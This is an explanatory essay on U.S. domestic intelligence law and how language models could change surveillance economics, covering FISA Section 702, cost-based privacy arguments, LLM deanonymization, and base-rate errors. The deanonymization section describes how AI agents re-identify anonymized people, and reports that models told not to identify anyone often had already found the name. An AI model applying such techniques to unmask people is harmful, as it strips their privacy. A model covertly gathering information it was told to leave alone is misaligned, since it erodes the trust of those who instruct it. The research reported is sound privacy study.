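# Can Legal Oversight of Domestic Intelligence Keep Pace with AI-Enabled Analysis?

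## The rules and bodies that control domestic intelligence in the United States

Domestic intelligence is the work a government does to learn about threats inside its borders, such as terrorism, espionage and sabotage, by collecting and studying information about people there. Unlike ordinary policing, it usually starts before anyone has committed a crime, and most of it never leads to a trial. The United States has no single agency for it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is both a police force and a security service, does the largest share. The Department of Homeland Security has an intelligence office that works from public sources and open interviews and exchanges reports with state and local police. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the military both have mainly foreign missions, but they still obtain Americans' emails, calls and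 records because Americans communicate with foreigners.

Congress and successive presidents wrote the rules for domestic intelligence with human analysts in mind, people who read slowly and look things up by typing a name or a number. Agencies can now give some of the reading to language models, AI systems that process and write text, and it is not clear that the same rules will work when a model does the reading.

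Most of the rules protect one legal group, U.S. persons. The term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), associations made up largely of these two groups, and most companies incorporated in the United States.

### Why the rules exist

In the late 1960s the U.S. Army spied on civilians at home. The program began because commanders wanted early warning of riots that their troops might have to put down, and it grew to cover marches, meetings and campus groups, many of them opposed to the Vietnam War. The Army used about 1,500 plainclothes agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, exposed the program in a magazine article in January 1970, and Senate hearings followed a year later.

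In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho investigated the FBI, the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the committee found that the executive branch had consistently watched people without warrants because of their political views, with no genuine security reason.

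In a series of reforms, Attorney General Edward Levi gave the FBI written guidelines for domestic security cases in 1976, the Senate and then the House set up permanent intelligence committees, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. The Supreme Court had declined to decide whether a president could order wiretaps for foreign intelligence without a warrant, which left the agencies unsure of their legal authority. FISA gave them clear authority, and in exchange they had to seek approval from a court.

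### Three legal routes to the data

Under FISA's original process, the government applies for an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), a panel of federal judges who sit mostly in secret. The application identifies or describes the target, gives the supporting facts under oath, states what kinds of communications the agency wants and for how long, and proposes ways to limit what the agency collects about Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. This is the process for tapping an American's phone inside the United States. Under a narrow exception, the Attorney General can approve surveillance of lines that only foreign powers use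 without a judge, if it is unlikely to pick up any U.S. person's communications.

Congress passed Section 702 of FISA in 2008 in response to the Bush administration's complaints about that procedure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the administration had collected communications outside FISA because it found the act too burdensome. The practice became public in 2005, and in 2007 the FISA Court insisted on deciding for itself whether each target had terrorist ties. The administration told Congress that case-by-case orders took "considerable resources" and left an "intelligence gap".

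Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves a program once a year but does not rule on individual targets. The agencies choose the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, and U.S. communications companies must hand over the targets' messages. An agency does not have to show probable cause; it only has to expect the target to have, send or receive foreign intelligence of a kind the court has approved.

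Section 702 surveillance operates on a scale that individual orders could hardly support. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. That year, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the White House, contained Section 702 information from the NSA, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog.

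The third route is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It governs collection that FISA leaves out, most of it abroad, where agencies can take data from foreign networks without an order to an American company. No court supervises this collection. The Attorney General approves each agency's procedures for handling information about U.S. persons, and the executive branch oversees its own compliance. The order also allows bulk collection, which in official usage means collection without a specific target. Section 702 does not allow bulk collection, because every acquisition under it starts from a chosen person. An order President Biden issued in October 2022 lists twelve legitimate objectives for intercepting communications and requires that the work be necessary and proportionate, including where it affects foreigners.

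Agencies can also simply buy personal data from commercial brokers, with no court order at all.

### One email, from collection to the FBI

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but the program continues under an earlier court approval, and its procedures still apply. Suppose a freight broker in Ohio emails a shipping agent in Dubai about a late container. The NSA suspects that the agent, who is not a U.S. person, knows who is buying missile parts.

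The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence have already given the FISA Court a certification that covers weapons proliferation, one of four now in force, along with targeting procedures that set out how the NSA must satisfy itself that a target is foreign and abroad. An NSA analyst applies these procedures to the agent, and the agent's American email provider starts handing over his messages, including those from the broker. Collecting the broker's messages this way is officially called incidental collection, and three federal appeals courts have held that it needs no warrant.

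The law limits this collection. The NSA gets only the messages the broker exchanges with the agent, not the rest of her mailbox. The agency may not target the agent as a pretext for reading her mail, a practice called reverse targeting. It also may not collect an email between two other people merely because the text mentions the agent.

**Storage.** Her email goes into a database in raw form. Analysts at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can access some of this raw data, depending on the certification. The FBI can normally receive it only if the targeted agent is relevant to an open, full national security investigation, and about 3% of targets met that test in 2025. Minimization procedures limit how long each agency may keep the email.

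**Search.** Months later, an analyst searches the database for the broker's address. For this query to be allowed, the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some, and frame the search so that it doesn't retrieve unnecessary material. The system records the search term.

At the FBI, the analyst must also write down those facts beforehand and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, except where someone's life or safety may be at risk. If the broker were a candidate for Congress, the bureau's Deputy Director would have to approve the search. No judge takes part in the approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal district court ruled in February 2025 that such a search presumptively requires a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

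All of this protects the broker against someone who searches for her, but an analyst reading through the agent's traffic can come across her email without typing her name.

**Report.** Suppose the container did hold missile parts. The NSA writes a report and, under the minimization procedures, masks her name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". The report may include her name if she consents, or if readers need it to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Officials who receive a masked report can ask for the name.

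**FBI use.** The report may go to the FBI. If the email is evidence of a crime, the agencies may keep it and pass it on for law enforcement. With a few exceptions, though, the FBI may not search Section 702 data only to find evidence of a crime. To monitor the broker, the bureau needs an individual FISA order or an ordinary criminal warrant, which the email could help it get. If prosecutors use Section 702 material against her in court, they have to tell her.

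The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has argued since 2014 that Section 702 would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because it does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. That seems right for the freight broker, because the government has her correspondence with only one man. It is less reassuring for a journalist, an aid worker or an immigrant with family abroad, who may be in touch with several targets. The argument also applies only to Section 702, since Executive Order 12333 and purchased data have no equivalent limit.

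### Who watches the agencies

Several bodies check domestic intelligence work. Many of the powers in the table date from 2024, when Congress last renewed Section 702. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

| Overseer | What it can see | Where its view or power stops |
|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Applications for individual orders; each year's Section 702 certifications and procedures; each agency's compliance record | Does not approve Section 702 targets or searches one by one; has no role under Executive Order 12333 |
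| Justice Department | Every Section 702 target, at least once a year; every FBI search that uses a U.S. person's details | Belongs to the executive branch, and its head signs the certifications |
| Inspectors general | Files and staff of their own agencies; at the Justice Department, a yearly sample of targeting decisions | Can recommend changes but not order them; national security reviews strain their resources |
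| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified documents and briefings on counterterrorism programs | Advises only; has no quorum |
| Congressional intelligence and judiciary committees | Counts of FBI searches, audit results, court opinions; senior members may attend FISA Court hearings | Depend largely on what the agencies report; can say little in public |

Although the court works in secret, its judges have often made the government amend its procedures or report back on compliance. Since 2024 they have also had to appoint at least one outside expert to argue about each year's certification, unless they find that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. In proceedings on individual targets, though, the government is the only party.

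The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to act. President Trump removed three members in January 2025, and the Board's April 2026 report lists only one, Beth Williams. Staff wrote the report, and the Board had no quorum to vote on it. The report is mostly favorable to Section 702, which it calls one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. It also credits the 2024 amendments with improving compliance at the FBI, which had often broken the search rules before 2023. The staff's access to classified material makes the findings more credible, but members of the other party had no chance to dissent.

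The public sees much less. The FISA Court approved the current Section 702 certification in March 2026. In April, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration to release the court's order within 15 days. The order was still secret in early December.

### The lapse of Section 702

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiration date, and it has changed the law mainly when those dates approached. The 2024 renewal ran to April 20, 2026. Congress first extended that deadline by ten days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress postponed it again on April 30, after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed the day before.

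Support for extending the FISA surveillance program then declined. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that much of the Democratic opposition arose because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. On June 5, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11, ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reported that a last short-term bill had failed in the House.

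The repeal took effect automatically on June 12 and removed all of FISA's Title VII, including the sections on targeting Americans abroad.

Collection did not stop, because the transition terms keep any authorization already in force valid until its own expiry date, and the March 2026 approval runs to March 17, 2027. Some commentators thought that companies might now refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service gives reasons to doubt this: the government's existing directives remain binding, the companies are still protected from lawsuits, and the FISA Court can still hold a company in contempt. The court faced a similar question in 2008 and held that it could still enforce directives issued before a predecessor law expired.

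As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, who expects "a very different 702" if the matter waits until next year. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications, a reform that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates have sought for years.

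If nothing passes by March 17, the government will generally need a court order for each target whose messages it wants from an American company. Shortly before the repeal, two Republican committee chairs, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order could go ahead without the yearly court review that Section 702 required.

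## How the cost of human labor has limited surveillance

American police have never needed a warrant to follow someone along a public street, and they may also sit outside a house for weeks and write down who visits. Few people had reason to worry, because secretly tailing one suspect takes a team, and no police force can afford many. According to a long-standing argument about surveillance law, legislators and judges left many kinds of watching unregulated because the expense kept them rare. If so, a technology that removes the expense also removes people's protection from surveillance, even if the law stays the same.

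### The tracker on Antoine Jones's Jeep

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012). Officers who suspected Antoine Jones of dealing cocaine attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep he drove and recorded its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and courts usually ask whether the government has violated a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In 1983 the Court had held that drivers on public roads have no such expectation about where they go. Under that precedent, the tracker recorded only what officers could lawfully have observed by following the Jeep.

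In United States v. Jones (2012), all nine justices found that a search had taken place but disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the officers' physical contact with the Jeep when they attached a GPS tracker. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the contact was trivial and the tracking was important. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car for four weeks would have taken many agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important case could have justified. Alito reasoned that people therefore expected the police not to do it, and that cheap long-term tracking violated that expectation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices accepted that part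 of his reasoning.

Scalia replied that the Court had never treated visual observation as a search, however many officers it took. Alito had accepted short-term tracking and found four weeks too long, but he did not say where the limit was. Scalia asked how the Court should treat two days of tracking a seller of stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Alito also conceded that people's expectations of privacy may shrink as they get used to new technology and surveillance gets cheaper. He thought legislation might be the best remedy, but Congress had passed no law on GPS tracking.

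### The price of an hour of tracking

Alito gave no figures for these costs, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They built on legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that high costs work like an unwritten right to privacy, which technology can abolish overnight. They valued an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits, and assumed that secretly following a target takes five agents positioned around the person. Fitting and removing a GPS tracker takes four hours of agents' time, and the tracker has a monthly fee of about $40.

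| Method | Agents needed | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit in five cars | Five at all times | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | Two at all times | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | Two, for two hours in all | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | None in the field | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Bankston and Soltani used these figures to propose a rule of thumb that a new surveillance method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. The rule fits the Court's decisions, but they derived it from those same cases. Tracking a car with a beeper, which the Court allowed on public roads in 1983, costs a little under half as much as a five-car pursuit. GPS costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper. A threshold of a fifth or a two-hundredth would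 separate the cases just as well, and Bankston and Soltani admit that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

At the time of *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following 3,000 people with agents instead, at five agents per person, would take 15,000 agents on duty at every hour, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed. To cover every shift with agents working the 50-hour weeks the FBI expects, it would need about 50,000.

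In their figures, Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of obtaining locations, not the cost of reviewing them, and they left data mining for later work. For an intelligence agency that already holds millions of messages, the main expense is reviewing them.

### How judges respond to cheaper surveillance

Alito's reasoning fits a pattern that *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) described a year earlier. Judges tighten the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals. Kerr compares judges to drivers trying to hold a steady speed in the mountains, who press the pedal uphill and ease off on the way down. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools and the law strikes some balance between them, which the flashlight, the telephone and the car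 each then upset.

Kerr's theory explains some rules that seem odd. Police need a warrant to search a house but not a car, which Kerr attributes to cars having helped criminals. They need a warrant to point a heat-sensing camera at a house because the camera gives them a new power. Slobogin (2012) objected that most of Kerr's examples don't strongly support the theory, and that it is really originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it. Kerr answered that judges need not go back to the eighteenth century, since any period before the new technology can be the baseline.

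Even if Kerr is right, his theory is only limited reassurance, because he claims that judges try to restore the balance but takes no position on whether they succeed. He also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology has settled down, because early rulings are likely to be wrong. That wait can last decades. The Court held in 1928 that tapping a phone line from the street was not a search, and it didn't abandon that approach until 1967.

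In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even a short period of a phone's location history is a search, partly because police could reconstruct anyone's movements with almost no effort. Police investigating a 2019 robbery had made Google hand over location records for phones near a Virginia credit union. Google received 982 such demands in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The majority went further than Alito had in *Jones* by refusing to make protection depend on how long the tracking lasts, and Alito dissented.

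The ruling came seven years after the search. By then, Google had moved the records onto users' own phones and said it could no longer answer such warrants, according to Just Security's commentary on the case, *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* (2026). *Chatrie* also concerned how the government obtains information, and an agency that reads through its existing database faster hasn't obtained anything new in that sense.

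### What it would cost to read a year of messages

In October 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. The table gives a rough comparison of what it would cost to have people or a language model read all of them once. A token, the unit in which models process text, is about three-quarters of an English word.

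| | Human readers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per message (assumed) | 1 minute | 500 tokens |
| Total effort | About 2,080 work-years of 2,000 hours | 125 billion tokens |
| Price | $50 an hour, Bankston and Soltani's rate | $1 per million tokens (assumed) |
| Total cost | About $208 million | About $125,000 |

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the model would cost $1.25 million. The price would have to rise to about $167 per million tokens before the model cost a tenth as much as the people, so the change easily meets Bankston and Soltani's threshold.

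Both totals are probably too low. Many of the messages are in foreign languages, and few people with a security clearance can read them. The model's total leaves out its written answers, the secure computers it would run on and the staff to maintain them. The figure for the volume of messages is also 15 years out of date.

The $208 million cost of human readers is about 0.4% of the roughly $54.6 billion the United States spent on its national intelligence program in 2011. The NSA could have paid for the readers if it had thought every message worth a minute. Most messages aren't, so labor costs gave the agency a reason to choose what to read but didn't make it impossible to read everything.

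Intelligence agencies could not read or listen to everything they collected in bulk. Under Executive Order 12333, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026). Listening to them all would have taken as many hours of staff time as the calls lasted. Software that transcribes and summarizes speech removes that limit.

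The shortage of readers also limited oversight. The same 2011 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion dealt with messages that the NSA took directly from the internet's main cables, often in bundles. The NSA had acquired more than 13.25 million of these items in six months, and the court wrote that meaningful review of all of them "is not feasible". NSA staff checked a random sample of 50,440 by hand. From the sample, the court learned that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, which the court had previously believed could happen only in theory.

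### Staff who object or leak

Manual surveillance also needs many people, and each of them might refuse, complain to an inspector general or talk to a reporter. In *Jones*, Sotomayor warned that GPS tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police abuse because it is cheap and secret. Quoting an earlier opinion, she described those checks as "limited police resources and community hostility". The community can't object to surveillance it doesn't know about, and the public has learned much of what it knows about secret programs from employees.

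Christopher Pyle, the former captain who exposed the Army's domestic spying, persuaded many other former agents to tell what they knew. According to Just Security, most public knowledge of collection under Executive Order 12333 comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Some officials object only inside the government. In 2004, acting Attorney General James Comey refused to certify part of President Bush's secret surveillance program as legal. He and FBI Director Robert Mueller prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to changes.

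The more people work on a secret program, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person exposes the program is then 78% with a staff of 1,500, the size of the Army's force of plainclothes agents, and 2% with a staff of 20. In practice these chances are not independent, since agencies recruit for loyalty and divide up secret work so that few people see the whole, but a smaller staff still means fewer potential witnesses.

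The effect of automation depends, though, on which jobs it eliminates. Pyle had taught at an Army intelligence school, Snowden was a contractor who administered computer systems, and Comey was a lawyer. None of them read intercepted messages for a living, and an agency that used a model for all its reading would still employ people in jobs like theirs. But it would lose the large group of ordinary analysts who see whose messages the agency reads and who could confirm a colleague's story.

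Human involvement was never a reliable check on surveillance. Hundreds of Army agents filed reports on peaceful meetings before Pyle wrote his article. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and military targeting in countries from the United States to China, and found that human oversight often failed because the people using the systems did not follow the rules.

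### Cheap search and manual abuse before language models

If labor costs were the main protection, surveillance should have surged whenever computers made it cheaper, and to some extent it did. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, the FBI ran 3.4 million searches on Americans in Section 702 data, according to *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* (2026), a brief from the AI policy group ARI. Some FBI searches broke the rules, including 141 in 2020 on activists arrested at protests over the murder of George Floyd, and others on campaign donors and journalists.

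Local police have cut costs by combining sources of surveillance data. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes "real-time crime centers" that bring feeds from street cameras, license plate readers and gunshot detectors into one room. The public also provides some of the labor and equipment. *Surveillance Deputies* (2023) points out that the state regularly seeks footage from doorbell cameras that civilians buy and install.

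These examples are hard to reconcile with a legal test based on cost. Searching a database for a name costs far less than a tenth as much as searching paper files, yet neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has required a warrant for every such search. Either judges should have intervened decades ago, or they respond to something besides cost, such as how intimate the information is.

High costs limit how many people a government can watch, but they don't prevent abuse, because the government can still choose those people for their politics. The cost argument is strongest on numbers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, besides well over 100,000 informants. At that ratio, the United States would need nearly two million full-time officers, and no American government has come close to paying for that. The argument is weaker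 on the choice of targets. Alito assumed that only an unusually important investigation could justify heavy spending, but the Army's domestic program had roughly one agent for every 67 people on file, and the Army decided that campus groups were important enough.

Language models make it cheaper to interpret text. With keyword search, an analyst has to know which word to type and then read the results. Just Security notes that the NSA already had sophisticated search tools by 2013, but that models can also combine thousands of documents and make sense of slang and indirect references. An agency can therefore ask a model to find everyone who seems to be organizing a protest, without starting from a name.

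### The costs that remain

AI can analyze only the data that an agency has obtained. The limits on Section 702 targeting still apply, and after *Chatrie*, police will generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from a company. These barriers are legal rather than economic, and they don't protect data that an agency already stores or can buy.

People also have to check the model's work, because language models make mistakes. Suppose a model flags one in a thousand of the 250 million messages, and an analyst spends ten minutes on each flagged message. Checking all 250,000 would take about 21 work-years and cost $2.1 million at $50 an hour, almost 17 times the assumed cost of having the model read the messages. Checking would become the largest expense, and an agency short of money would be tempted to do less of it.

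Acting on a result can cost even more, because interviews, arrests and trials need agents, prosecutors and courtrooms, which a model doesn't supply. Other responses require less labor. ARI reports that the Department of Homeland Security has bought tools that combine social media monitoring with visa records and produce automated threat assessments of foreigners on visas. Surveillance can also do harm when no official acts on it, because people who think the government may be watching become more careful about what they say and whom they meet, as Sotomayor warned in *Jones*.

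Lawmakers could set a legal limit on surveillance to replace the one that scarce human labor used to impose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose capping the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. Such a cap would restrain an AI model only if the model's reading counted as a search, which is far from clear under current law.

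## What language models can extract from bulk data, and how often they err

For decades, intelligence software has connected records by finding details they share. If a phone number in one person's call log also appears on another person's visa application, the software links the two people. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives the example of FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used it to combine government and commercial records to find connections between people that its agents didn't know about.

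With enough purchased location data, these tools can reconstruct someone's daily routine. But they need data already sorted into fields such as name, number and date. Emails, call transcripts and forum posts aren't sorted this way, and older software could do much less with them.

A language model can fill in the fields itself. It could read a year of the Ohio freight broker's emails to Dubai and list her employer, town, working hours and son's college, even if she mentioned each only once, in passing. Software can then match that list against other records.

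### Search by meaning

A keyword search misses a message if the writer used different words. To search by meaning, software first runs every stored message through a model that turns it into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The vector for "The container is stuck at customs" is therefore close to the one for "they won't release our shipment", although the two sentences share no important words.

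The analyst's question also becomes a vector, and the software scores each message by the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

In the formula, q is the vector for the question and m is the vector for the message. A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The software returns the messages with the highest scores, so a search for protest organizers can turn up someone who never wrote the word "protest", as Just Security notes.

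Similarity scores are a rough guide, though. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 candidates. They set the system so that 99% of the matches it offered were correct. Vector search, which compares text by meaning, found 4.4% of the true matches on its own. When a language model also compared the 100 closest candidates and a stronger model checked its choice, the system found 45.1%. An older method that compared attributes such as cities and job titles found 0.1%. Vector search is useful mainly because it cuts 89,000 candidates to 100, few enough for a model to compare closely.

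### Putting names to anonymous text

Lermen and colleagues also tested a model as an agent, meaning that it searched the web, read the results and decided what to do next without a person's help. For 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, they summarized the users' posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, less than the cost of five minutes of an FBI agent's time at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed. The sample made the task easier, because people who link to their real names are not trying to hide.

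A more realistic test draws on 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025 with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out the 24 scientists who had discussed published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later named nine of 33 scientists from the same set, judging the matches by hand.

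Those samples contained the easiest cases. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran the model on all 1,250 interviews, and it consistently named 43 people (3.4%), but they had no list of true names to check these against. To test the models on interviews with known answers, they generated 822 artificial ones from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. Three models retested without web access still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

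Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. A university and a research topic may together fit only one person, while a film credit applies to a whole cast. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents identified scientists by inferring a narrow research field from a description of someone's methods, collecting papers from that field, and ruling out authors whose role or project dates did not match.

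Removing names gives little protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names in 143 artificial interviews whose speakers at least one model had previously identified. At least one model still identified 85% of the speakers. When Wen and Li instead told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search.

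These experiments probably overstate what an agency could do with a person who has little public presence, since Wen and Li chose people with public web pages. But the researchers could search only the open web, while an agency could compare the text with travel records, phone data and other people's messages. The same technique could reveal the masked names in intelligence reports.

### Inferring traits that nobody stated

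In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could use ordinary online posts to infer where people lived, what work they did and how much they earned, without knowing their names. A skilled investigator could have noticed the same clues, but hiring one would have cost far more.

Later research extended this to politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats using their posts on topics other than politics. Results were measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 on users of Debate.org, who had stated their party, and 0.80 on Reddit users. Posts about religion revealed much more than posts about sport or music. The models also picked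 up on cultural references that have become political, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

An F1 of 0.80 means the model was right roughly four times in five. Real populations would be harder to classify, since the model chose between only two options and the Reddit users were popular contributors to partisan forums. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the same test.

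The errors in such inferences are systematic. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked a model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. It did well on country (F1 of 0.86) and poorly on age (0.51). The model took technical topics as a sign of a male writer and fluent English as a sign of an American, so it classed half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It also failed to place anyone aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

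Mistakes about nationality would be a particular problem for intelligence agencies, because a model that infers from someone's English whether they are a U.S. person could be wrong about who gets legal protection. Americans who write in poor English would presumably be most at risk of losing that protection.

### Invented facts, overconfidence and unstable answers

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in an April 2026 speech that the agency had already used AI to generate an intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in the report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) does not make that claim in its account of the speech. Ellis said AI tools would not "do the thinking for our analysts", but predicted that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents.

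Language models sometimes invent facts and state them as fluently as true ones. In re-identification, they may falsely link a real person to the data. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name was in the search results but the model chose a different identity. In 82% of them, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

A model's stated confidence helps filter out errors, but only if someone has tested that model. Wen and Li asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers. For six setups, 89% to 97% of the answers rated "high" or "very high" were correct. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in only 44% of the answers it rated "high", compared with 97% of those it rated "very high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without web access, and the accuracy of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%.

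Answers can also change when someone repeats a question. Wen and Li ran the model on the 1,250 real interviews, and it named an individual for 72 of them when asked directly. They repeated each of those searches up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, twice with high confidence. Thirty of the 72 failed this test. An analyst who asked only once could not have told those 30 from the rest.

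Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. On the 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the speakers, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) at its highest reasoning setting identified 95%.

Analysts could catch many of the remaining errors, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this less likely. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. The article gives no experimental evidence of how often this happens. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. The person named in a false warning could lose an immigration benefit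 or end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

### Why an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people

Suppose an agency has a model for identifying people who are planning violence, and the model is far more accurate than any in these studies. It catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The agency runs it on 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are real threats.

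| | Real threats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 299,997,000 |
| Flagged | 2,970 | 299,997 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 299,697,003 |

The model flags about 303,000 people, of whom only 2,970 are threats, so about 1% of flags are correct. Investigating each flagged person for one working day would occupy about 1,200 agents for a year.

The result follows from how rare the threats are. If p is the share of people who are threats, c the share of threats that the model catches and w the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

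share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

If only one person in 100,000 is someone the search is meant to find, a model that wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 will produce far more false flags than true ones. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

The model still has some use, because a flagged person is about a thousand times more likely to be a threat than someone picked at random. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy checked everyone on the list, it would leave about 2,940 real threats and 300 innocent people. That independence is hard to achieve, because a second model that reads the same messages will probably make many of the same mistakes.

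The arithmetic also changes if the agency starts with a short list. Among 3,000 contacts of known terrorists, of whom 30 are threats, the original model would flag about 30 real threats and three innocent people. The base-rate problem is therefore a much weaker argument against using a model in an investigation that already has suspects than against scanning whole populations.

It gives even less protection against political surveillance. Tens of millions of Americans support each party, so even a moderately accurate model that sorts people by party can be right about most of them. The same tool is much better suited to listing a government's opponents than to finding terrorists, who are rare.

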